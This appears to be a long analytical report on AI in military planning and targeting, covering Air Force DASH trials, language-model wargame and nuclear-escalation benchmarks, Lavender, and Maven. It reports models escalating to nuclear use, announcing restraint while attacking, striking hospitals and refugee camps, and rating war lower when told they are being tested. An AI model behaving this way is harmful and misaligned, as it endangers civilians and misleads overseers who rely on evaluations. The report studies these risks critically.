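Checking all 6,000 proposals at a minute each would take one person 100 hours. In practice nobody would try, because the software ranks its proposals and a battle manager can check just the top one for each problem, or 20 in total. If the top-ranked proposals are no better than the rest, about six of the 20 will be bad at 70 percent validity. At 97 percent, there is still a 46 percent chance that at least one is bad, assuming errors occur independently.

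A good ranking would improve these odds. But errors may not be independent, since a tool that ignores cloud cover may make the same mistake in every proposal for that day. The errors in DASH-2 were also subtle, and Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors take more expertise to catch. Because of automation bias, people who have just seen a long run of good proposals may not look for them.

### What does "viable" mean?

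The claim that AI plans better than people rests mainly on DASH-3, where the best tool's plans were 97 percent "viable and tactically valid". Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* does not define the phrase. The Air Force evaluated the plans itself, and the published accounts do not say who the judges were, what criteria they used or whether they knew which plans came from software. Ohlund says the tools considered risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces, but he does not mention civilians.

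The comparison also put the human planners at a disadvantage. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund explained that the scenario deliberately took them outside their normal training. They had one hour, about 20 pages of new material and unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. One was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People forgot or misremembered what they had read, while the best tools retained all of it. The company that scored 97 percent had also cleaned up the spreadsheets and reworked the written guidance so that its software could use them. Its score was the best among several tools, and the Air Force did not publish the others, whereas the 48 percent was for the human planners overall.

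The trial still supports the narrow claim that, with well-prepared data, at least one tool could solve a defined tactical problem faster and more reliably than people new to it. Tired people also face unfamiliar problems in war, and software that stores every missile's range is useful then. Ohlund himself said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of their plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on.

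DASH-3 also barely tested for the kind of mistake the general had described after DASH-2. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The published accounts do not describe an enemy who studied the plans and changed tactics, which is a serious gap given the results of Huang and Vidra and their colleagues.

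The trials in 2026 were more demanding. In May the Air Force linked tools for all three tasks, so that one company's output became another's input. Henley's (2026) *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* reports a captain's claim that his team could now finish five or six assignments in the time one had taken a week earlier. The battle managers judged the tools' reasoning themselves, with the developers sitting behind them, which helps improve the software but is not an independent assessment. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes Ohlund as saying that the analysis was still under way. A further trial that summer added changing rules of engagement and problems with no perfect answer, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for speed or viability.

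### From single strikes to campaigns

The DASH results do not extend far beyond such tactical problems. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions in four areas, and its experiments have concentrated on the 13 in battle management, according to DefenseScoop. Battle planning is a separate area. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) notes that public tests of systems covering the whole planning process are scarce and attributes this to secrecy, even though two of the three researchers work for South Korea's defence ministry and its defence research agency.

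The best public evidence on campaign planning comes from *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), which tested 20 language models on ten crisis scenarios. For each scenario, the models were given ten to twelve documents of the kind a joint staff might receive, which were incomplete and partly contradictory. The models were asked for a mission analysis, which sets out the problem before anyone proposes a course of action. Another language model graded the answers against a total of 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements written by experts.

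The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right. On average, models met 58 percent of the requirements when one document stated the answer, 49 percent when they had to combine facts, and 33 percent when they had to infer something no document stated. They were weakest at identifying what the commander still needed to know. Giving the models more time to reason made no consistent difference.

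About six in ten failures were omissions. In a scenario about protecting civilians in Cuba, one model listed the regime's vulnerabilities and separately proposed publishing evidence of killings, but never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime. Similarly, a brief for the river crossing might give the bridge's weight limit and the tanks' weight without concluding that the tanks need another way across. A reviewer would find no false sentence to correct in such a brief. The models also made outright mistakes, usually three to five per brief, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

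It is unclear whether a human staff would do better. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human-written briefs for comparison, because a planning team needs a week or more to write one. The low human score in DASH-3 is a reason not to assume that people would get everything right. The grading is also uncertain. Four trained planners checked 190 of the verdicts, each on a single requirement, and split evenly on 26. If experts disagree that often about single requirements, anyone reporting the share of whole plans that are viable should at least describe who judged them.

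In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe two wargames at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which officers used Donovan, a system from Scale AI, which also built MA-Bench. Donovan ran on GPT-4o, a much older model than those in the benchmark. Early in one game, set in the Pacific, a team asked Donovan for a plan, which looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed this about half an hour into the game, and one of them still answered, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

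In the other exercise, student strategists had to propose a US policy after a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan, and the lead facilitator noticed the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf infer that language models cannot reason about situations without precedent and that no amount of prompting would help. One exercise cannot support such a broad conclusion, especially since the students missed Taiwan too and the article does not mention anyone asking Donovan what they had overlooked. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. Still, it fits the pattern of omissions that MA-Bench found in newer models, and it suggests that software trained on human writing may not reliably catch what a staff overlooks.

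The students did depart from the software in one respect, finally proposing a policy far less aggressive than the one Donovan had first recommended.

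## How do language models behave in simulated wars and crises?

Donovan's aggressive first recommendation was a single answer from one classroom exercise. Since 2024, researchers have run simulations in which language models lead invented countries or advise real ones, to see how readily the models escalate a conflict by increasing its intensity or scope, up to nuclear use.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Schneider and colleagues had five off-the-shelf models play the leaders of invented nations. All five escalated in some form, and the researchers found it hard to predict when. The models tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Some justified their choices by citing deterrence or the advantage of striking first.

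In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame between the US and China that had no nuclear options. Later papers describe the results differently. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, writes that the models were "significantly more aggressive" than the experts. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, quotes the original paper's more cautious wording, that the models' responses "can be more aggressive and significantly affected by changes in the scenario". The finding that changes in the scenario affect the models' responses has held up especially well.

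### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne, of King's College London, built a much more elaborate game. In each match, two players led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers around 1960. The players were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six matches, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 matches and 329 turns.

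On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action. The two did not have to match, so a model could announce restraint while attacking. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Nuclear moves, including warnings, carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that made the action one to three steps more severe. The opponent saw the result but did not learn that it was an accident.

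The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

| Model | Battlefield nuclear use or higher | Threat against major cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the first of these levels in 95 percent of games. That figure may slightly overstate actual use, because it includes every step from the first battlefield strike upwards, and two of the higher steps are threats.

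All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, by the fourth turn of a scenario in which it had been told that whoever struck first would probably survive. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step and the accident rule raised it to all-out war, although some footnotes in the paper describe these as choices. In one of them, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat on turn 18 but carried out only a conventional attack. On turn 19 it ordered several nuclear strikes, "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater", and an accident turned them into an attack on cities. Its opponent, Gemini, had predicted a conventional offensive.

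The models made no concessions in about 650 choices, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times. Losing models sometimes reduced the violence, but they never accommodated the opponent or withdrew from what they held.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns, while twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in 17 percent of its games and lost all four against other models, so testing it only in open-ended crises would have made it look cautious. With a deadline, it reached that level in every game and won six out of eight. Claude's wins fell from six out of six without a deadline to two out of six with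 one.

However, the games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios. In one, the player was told that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and in another that its government faced destruction. Payne acknowledges that the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. The best evidence that the deadline itself mattered comes from a dispute over mining rights, whose description does not mention nuclear weapons. Whoever held more territory after 15 turns would win everything, and GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in both of its games against other models.

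The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two sides' actions was wider. A large enough lead won the game. A side that made a concession therefore lost territory and got nothing in return. The rules did not force either side to use nuclear weapons, since two copies of GPT-5.2 once played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings. But the complete absence of concessions may be due as much to the rules of this game as to the models.

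### The same question, five times

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked simpler questions on a far larger scale. The team came from CSIS and Scale AI, the company behind Donovan. Its experts wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 concern how far to escalate in a crisis. The rest cover arms control, other states' nuclear programmes, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by swapping countries and adding sentences, then gave each prompt to eight models five times, producing about 380,000 responses.

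In the escalation scenarios, each model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The combined share of answers recommending the two nuclear options ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM. Both models are Chinese, so the developer's country does not explain the difference between them. Nearly all the nuclear answers were threats. Every model recommended using nuclear force in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never recommended it.

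The models' recommendations depended heavily on which country they advised. In otherwise identical scenarios, they recommended a nuclear option 31 percent of the time for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. This gap may reflect differences in the states' doctrines rather than bias. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Wording had a smaller effect. Adding that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response raised the rate by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM.

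A model's restraint in one area did not carry over to another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it rejected arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models.

The models' answers were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of these prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Part of this inconsistency comes from a setting that lets chance influence which words a model produces. Reducing this randomness would make the answers more consistent, but not necessarily better.

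For someone who relies on advice, inconsistency can be as bad as aggression. Suppose a software adviser recommends a nuclear threat in a fifth of its answers, always in the same kinds of crisis. Its users can find out what triggers the recommendation, argue with it, and discount it, as they would with a colleague known to be a hawk. This would be harder if the adviser made the recommendation just as often but unpredictably.

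The second adviser recommends nuclear threats at random. If five officers separately ask it the same question, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one of them gets a nuclear threat. An officer who gets one can't tell from the answer that the others probably got something milder. An officer who wants a tough option can keep asking until one appears, and a military that runs a test only once before buying the software learns little about what the next answer will be. DeepSeek behaved much like this adviser, with 78 percent of its nuclear recommendations coming on prompts that got a non-nuclear answer in another run.

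Consistent models are not always safer. Gemini gave the same answer five times for 72 percent of the escalation prompts, more than any of the other seven models, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

### Strikes on hospitals and refugee camps

A model can give unlawful advice long before a war turns nuclear. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapts the simulation by Rivera and colleagues to test whether models follow the principle of distinction, the rule in the law of war that armed forces must distinguish civilian from military targets and attack only the military ones.

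Drinkall ran 90 simulations of an air war, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each simulation, a single model controlled six invented nations for 14 turns. The 30 available actions included strikes on five military targets, five targets with both civilian and military uses (such as a bridge or a power station), and five civilian targets (including a hospital and a refugee camp).

Llama ordered at least one strike on a civilian target in 67 percent of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third, and Gemini in 17 percent. The rate per decision was much lower. Llama averaged about 3.5 civilian strikes per simulation, or 1.4 percent of the 252 actions that six nations could take at up to three each per turn. Rarity does not make bombing a hospital any more lawful, and automation bias makes a rare bad proposal easier to miss.

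The average number of estimated civilian deaths per strike also rose, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall based the estimate for each civilian or mixed-use target on three past attacks of the same kind. These estimates are too rough to predict real casualties, but they allow comparisons between models and between stages of a war. Drinkall concedes that the action list may have encouraged aggression, since half the actions on it were strikes.

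The three models are now old. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that current models, including GPT-6 Astra, usually complied when asked to find people and targets in drone and satellite images, and often targeted civilians. Finding targets is a different task from advising a commander, but the result gives no reason to think that the problem is gone in newer models.

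### How much of this carries over to real use?

None of these tests closely resembles the work of a military staff. Most of the countries are invented, and the models cannot consult allies or wait for better intelligence. They must also choose from a fixed list, which might push them towards options they would not have thought of. Jensen and colleagues checked this by adding "None of the above" to a sample of their prompts. Models picked it in 19 percent of the escalation answers. In the benchmark as a whole, they mostly used it to combine listed options or attach conditions to them. A fixed list therefore hides some nuance but does not seem to cause the pattern of answers.

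The set-up as a whole matters far more. GPT-5.2 happens to have taken part in three of these studies, with wildly different results:

| Study | Situation | GPT-5.2's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | A game it is expected to win, in which a nuclear launch wins at once and the enemy cannot retaliate | Launched in every English-language run |
| Payne, deadline | A crisis with 12 to 20 turns | Reached the level of nuclear use in every game |
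| Payne, no deadline | A crisis with up to 40 turns | Reached that level in 17% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation to a real state | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

The rates are not strictly comparable, because a model has many chances to use nuclear weapons in a long game but only one in a single question. Even so, a claim about how aggressive GPT-5.2 is means little unless it specifies the situation. The instructions written for a military assistant may shape its advice as much as the choice of model does.

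Even the language a simulation is run in can affect what a model does. In a version of Touchent's game that the player was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of the English runs and in none of the Japanese ones.

Models also respond differently when told they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average was 21, but it fell to 7 when the prompt opened with a sentence saying that this was a test of the model's alignment with human values, and all 20 models gave lower scores. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the models without that sentence, while civilian victims had the largest influence on 12 of them with it. A test that is recognisably about safety may therefore make a model look less aggressive than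 it would be in a military headquarters, and a game that tells the model to win may make it look more aggressive.

Calling models aggressive implies a comparison, but neither Jensen and colleagues nor Drinkall had people answer the same questions. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), by contrast, in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and options that groups of students at US universities had received in four crisis exercises, on subjects such as Taiwan and Greenland. The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round. In the second, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 percent, close to the 17 to 33 percent expected from picking at random among each decision's three to six options.

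The evidence that models decide differently from people is stronger than the evidence that they are more aggressive. Both the models and the students chose harsher actions in the second round, and the students were somewhere in the middle of the range. The students were not generals, however, and another group of students might have chosen differently.

Most of these results also concern models that their makers have since replaced. Chupilkin's panel is more recent and includes GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Fitoussi's *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (2026) informally tests still newer models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck China in 10 of 12 runs when it played the United States, but never struck the United States when it played China in the same scenario. The samples are tiny, and Fitoussi reports that Claude's tendency to weigh lives by nationality did not appear in Opus 5.5, a model from the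 same family, so a result for one model may not hold for related models or successors. There is also no good theory for predicting how untested models will behave. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports a wargame between two nuclear powers and answers its title question with "We Don't Know".

Researchers disagree about what to do with such simulations. Payne thinks they could become a powerful tool for studying crises if researchers first establish where the models reason like people and where they don't. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, wants a stricter rule that no wargame using language models should inform planning, doctrine or crisis response without a safety case, which is a documented argument for its safety that outsiders can audit. Part of the problem is that a model can both play the countries and decide what happens to them. If the model acting as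 referee rules that a nuclear threat made the enemy retreat, the staff may draw a lesson from an outcome the model invented.

Matlin's rule is better for real plans, at least while models give the same answer all five times to fewer than half of the escalation questions. The rule would still allow experiments like Payne's, because Matlin supports using wargames to expose the failures of models that might influence decisions.

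### What have governments promised?

Hardly anyone wants a language model to decide on nuclear war. Scale AI, which sells software to the US military, rejects the idea in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026). According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have pledged in some form to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The seven are the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan, and the exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

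The US and China went a little further in 2026. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

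Bessent's statement covers military decisions in general, not nuclear weapons specifically. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. "Involved" is also a weaker word than "in control", since an officer with 72 seconds to approve a target is involved in the decision but may have little control over it.

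Even under a strict promise of human control, software could influence a president's decisions in a nuclear crisis. Before the president decides, someone has to summarise what the enemy is doing, estimate what it wants, and draft the options. If a language model does some of this work and lists a nuclear threat among three options, the president has to consider a threat that advisers might not have thought to propose. Jensen and colleagues describe the pledges of human control as covering the use of nuclear weapons, whereas the models in their benchmark recommended threatening to use them, in up to 22 percent of answers. The researchers worry that such advice could make nuclear threats seem more normal. In Payne's games, nuclear moves, from warnings to strikes, led the other side to de-escalate only a quarter of the time.

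## Do people keep control when AI prepares their decisions?

Governments that use AI in command usually promise that a person will approve every attack. Approval is easy to record, but it gives that person control only if they have a real chance to notice a mistake and refuse.

### How an approval can lose its substance

Suppose software at the river proposes 40 artillery targets in an hour, and one officer has to approve them, with 90 seconds for each. Two are mistakes, including the farm trailer that the image recognition program took for a bridge carrier. If a proper check against a second source takes ten minutes, the officer can check only six targets in that hour. If the officer picks them at random, there is a 72 percent chance that neither mistake is among them. The corps could assign more officers or attack fewer targets, so the time pressure is partly its commander's choice.

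The officer may also trust the software too much, which is called automation bias and leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the officer follows wrong advice and shells the trailer. In an error of omission, the officer fails to act because the software gave no warning, for example by not looking for refugees in a wood that the map shows as empty. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, so people may check a better tool less carefully.

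Control also depends on how software presents a target. Adding a box marked "bridge carrier, 94 percent" to a picture shifts an officer from needing a reason to fire to looking for a reason not to. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) are wary even of the word "support", because such software can also weaken the role of the person it is supposed to help.

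Responsibility can also be spread across so many people that none of them feels very responsible. The analyst confirms the label, the lawyer relies on the analyst, the commander relies on both, and the programmers never see the target. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe the fear that people who can share the blame with a machine will take less care. Some ethicists also worry that officers who rarely make hard moral judgements will lose the ability to make them.

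People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to follow it. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In 2003, by contrast, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air defence missiles helped cause two accidents that killed three people.

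### Do people trust the software too much?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how readily people change their minds on a machine's advice. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, using features such as the shape of its tail. In most rounds, participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

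People who knew little about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent among those with a moderate background in AI and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. This is plausible, but the lower rate in the top group is based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer is also not necessarily a mistake, because some of the advice was right.

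Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Across the easier rounds with AI advice, whether that advice was right or wrong, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time and the civilians 9.0 percent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task.

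The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But in the experiment, advice from a "tested" source was just as likely to be wrong. In a real headquarters, a supplier's exaggerated claims about testing could have the same effect.

The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and conclude that aversion is more common than automation bias. The 45 percent figure is probably too high. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, of which four in nine, or about 524, should have included AI advice. The analysis covers 516, nearly all of them, so it appears to include rounds in which the cadet's first answer already matched the advice. If so, a cadet who answered correctly at first and kept that answer would count as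 having rejected correct advice.

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if many civilians were at risk. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The study's abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), adds that explanations led people to weigh the recommendations more thoughtfully.

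This is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers simply follow the software's recommendations. But soldiers can approve fewer of the strikes it proposes without catching its mistakes. Shereshevsky himself warns against reading too much into a single study.

In Australia, Dobos and colleagues had 81 trainee officers watch short videos and decide whether to shoot a person who might be carrying a rifle or a camera. Some videos had labels like those an image recognition program produces, and some of these labels were wrong. The labels made no statistically significant difference to the decisions, although such a small experiment could have missed a modest effect. The trainees also knew that the labels might be wrong and could check them by looking at the person, whereas an officer who receives a name and a score has nothing so easy to check.

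Senior officers also say they are cautious about AI. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at two US war colleges, who trusted AI more when it was precise, served non-lethal purposes, and remained under human control and international oversight. They may act differently under pressure than their survey answers suggest.

Training and clear explanations therefore seem to help people keep control. But each person in the aircraft and video experiments made only ten or twelve decisions, and no superior was demanding more targets. In a war, such orders may influence decisions more than the psychological effects seen in these experiments.

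### Gospel and Lavender

The most serious allegations about such orders concern Israel's war in Gaza and come from the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. The outlets first described Gospel, a system that proposes buildings to attack, and then, in April 2024, Lavender, which marks people as potential targets. Common Dreams reports that the journalist Yuval Abraham spoke to six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets in Gaza.

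By their account, summarised in Fortune (2024), Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants from data such as photos, phone records and social media connections. The training data also included some civil defence workers. Lavender then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, and at one point it listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. Israeli intelligence knew that the system was only 90 percent accurate. If that means nine in ten people on the list were militants, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not.

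The officers said that early in the war the army let them adopt Lavender's lists without having to examine the intelligence behind them. A Longreads excerpt (2024) quotes one who said he spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was a man. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement on its website, reported by The Washington Times (2024), it said that it uses no AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives" and that its information systems are only tools for analysts. According to The Conversation, it also says analysts must examine each target independently. In a statement quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the military called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that Lavender is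 a list of confirmed operatives who may be attacked.

These accounts contradict each other less than they appear to. A database can also produce scores, and officers can treat a list as confirmed even if its makers never meant it that way. Opinio Juris notes that the military does not seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The dispute is over how carefully people checked those targets. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, concludes that the evidence points to speed rather than accuracy, but that nobody can fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

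Later reporting has not settled the dispute. In a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, a former military leader said that software had cut a week's work to 30 minutes. The investigation also found that intelligence passed to senior leaders did not indicate whether it came from human analysts. If so, those leaders could not have known which reports needed a closer look. Kahn and colleagues, citing the same investigation, think the claim that officers had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders required before a strike.

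If officers had permission to skip the checks, the blame would shift from the software to the commanders. The failure to check would have been a matter of policy, and better training against automation bias would not have fixed it. Abraham also reported that people had set a permissive policy on how many civilians a strike could kill. The death toll in Gaza therefore cannot by itself show how much harm Lavender caused, although a long list of targets would have made such a policy deadlier.

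### The 2026 war with Iran

Epic Fury, the US operation against Iran, raised the same questions in a much larger air campaign. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They cite a Pentagon total of 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, puts the total at 13,500 and says that Maven supported almost all of the strikes. "Supported" could mean anything from proposing the target to showing it on a map.

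The pace alone doesn't show how well people checked the targets. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Ten officers each working a 12-hour shift would have had about seven minutes per target, while a hundred would have had 72 minutes. The published figures don't include the number of reviewers or what they had to check. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 worried that targeting may outpace human verification (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They had reason to worry, but their warning is not a finding about particular strikes.

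No published investigation seems to have established what part AI played, if any, in the deadly strike on a school in Minab. An image recognition program might have mislabelled the school, an old database might have listed it as a military building, or a person might have made the mistake without AI. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The US is documented to have used Maven and Claude for targeting in this war, but the claim that they caused the strike on the school is speculation.

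### Can AI make strikes more careful?

Supporters of military AI argue that it can protect civilians. Exhausted people overlook or misremember things and work from outdated lists. Software can compare a proposed target with every known hospital in seconds, warn that a vehicle does not match its description, and give staff more time for difficult cases. At the river, a program that detected that the supposed bridge carrier had been ploughing a field all morning might save a farmer's life. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (June 2026), AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians".

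The fact sheet gives no data, but there is some experimental support. Horowitz and Kahn found that, among participants who had done badly in the practice rounds, those with more background in AI made better use of its advice. The share of good decisions about whether to follow the advice rose from around 50 to nearly 70 percent. According to Kahn and colleagues, believing the machine would have saved an airliner in the real-life case of the Vincennes.

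Greater accuracy per strike does not guarantee fewer civilian deaths. Suppose a staff attacks 100 targets and ten are mistakes. If software halves the error rate but the staff then attacks 400 targets, it makes 20 mistakes. Shereshevsky raises a related problem that would remain even if every target were lawful. The law permits attacks on military targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often held back because they couldn't find or strike everything. In his illustration, a human process might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system finds 50 a day. He and Yuval Shany fear that having so many targets will weaken restraint. A defender of the software could reply that more strikes might end a war sooner. Shereshevsky concedes that nobody knows whether a state fighting a bitter urban war would destroy much less without it.

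Evidence from the field is scarce. Shabibi (2026) worked with the monitoring group Airwars on *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, which examines US strikes in Somalia, where Maven's image recognition arrived in December 2017. The table uses figures reported secondhand in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

| | Two years before | Two years after |
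|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to the US | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So the larger number of strikes accounts for roughly two thirds of the increase, and more deaths per strike account for the rest. These figures don't show that AI was the cause. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, where looser rules applied, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI. But the figures are evidence against any claim that Maven visibly made strikes safer for civilians in its first two years in Somalia.

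One case from Syria shows how hard it is to assign blame even when AI's role is known. According to a summary of the same investigation in Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, Maven detected a vehicle carrying a farm labourer and two friends during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State's leader. A ground commander then called in an attack. The friends were killed and the labourer lost his right arm. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but a person made the fatal judgment about who was in it. The US military rejected the labourer's claim and never released the results of a second review.

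The Pentagon is making such questions harder to answer. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. The Pentagon will need records like these to prove any reduction in civilian harm from AI.

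### Which rules apply?

The law of armed conflict applies whatever tools a military uses. Besides the principle of distinction, it prohibits attacks in which the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. It also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. How much checking this requires depends on what counts as feasible. The officer at the river can check six targets an hour but not 40. A commander might say that more checking was not feasible at that pace, and a critic would answer that the commander chose the pace.

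The critic seems right to me, at least where waiting would not endanger anyone.

Shereshevsky and Shany consider stricter rules for strikes that rely on decision support. The law could presume a strike illegal if it harms more than a fixed number of civilians, or permit such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky admits that high-value targets would be hard to define, and that defenders might respond by hiding more of their forces among civilians.

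US policy is clearer about weapons than about the software that helps choose their targets. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, last revised in 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes functions such as pointing out and prioritising targets, so the directive arguably covers targeting software built into a weapon. It does not clearly cover a separate platform like Maven, which sends proposals to a headquarters, and it was not written for language models that draft plans.

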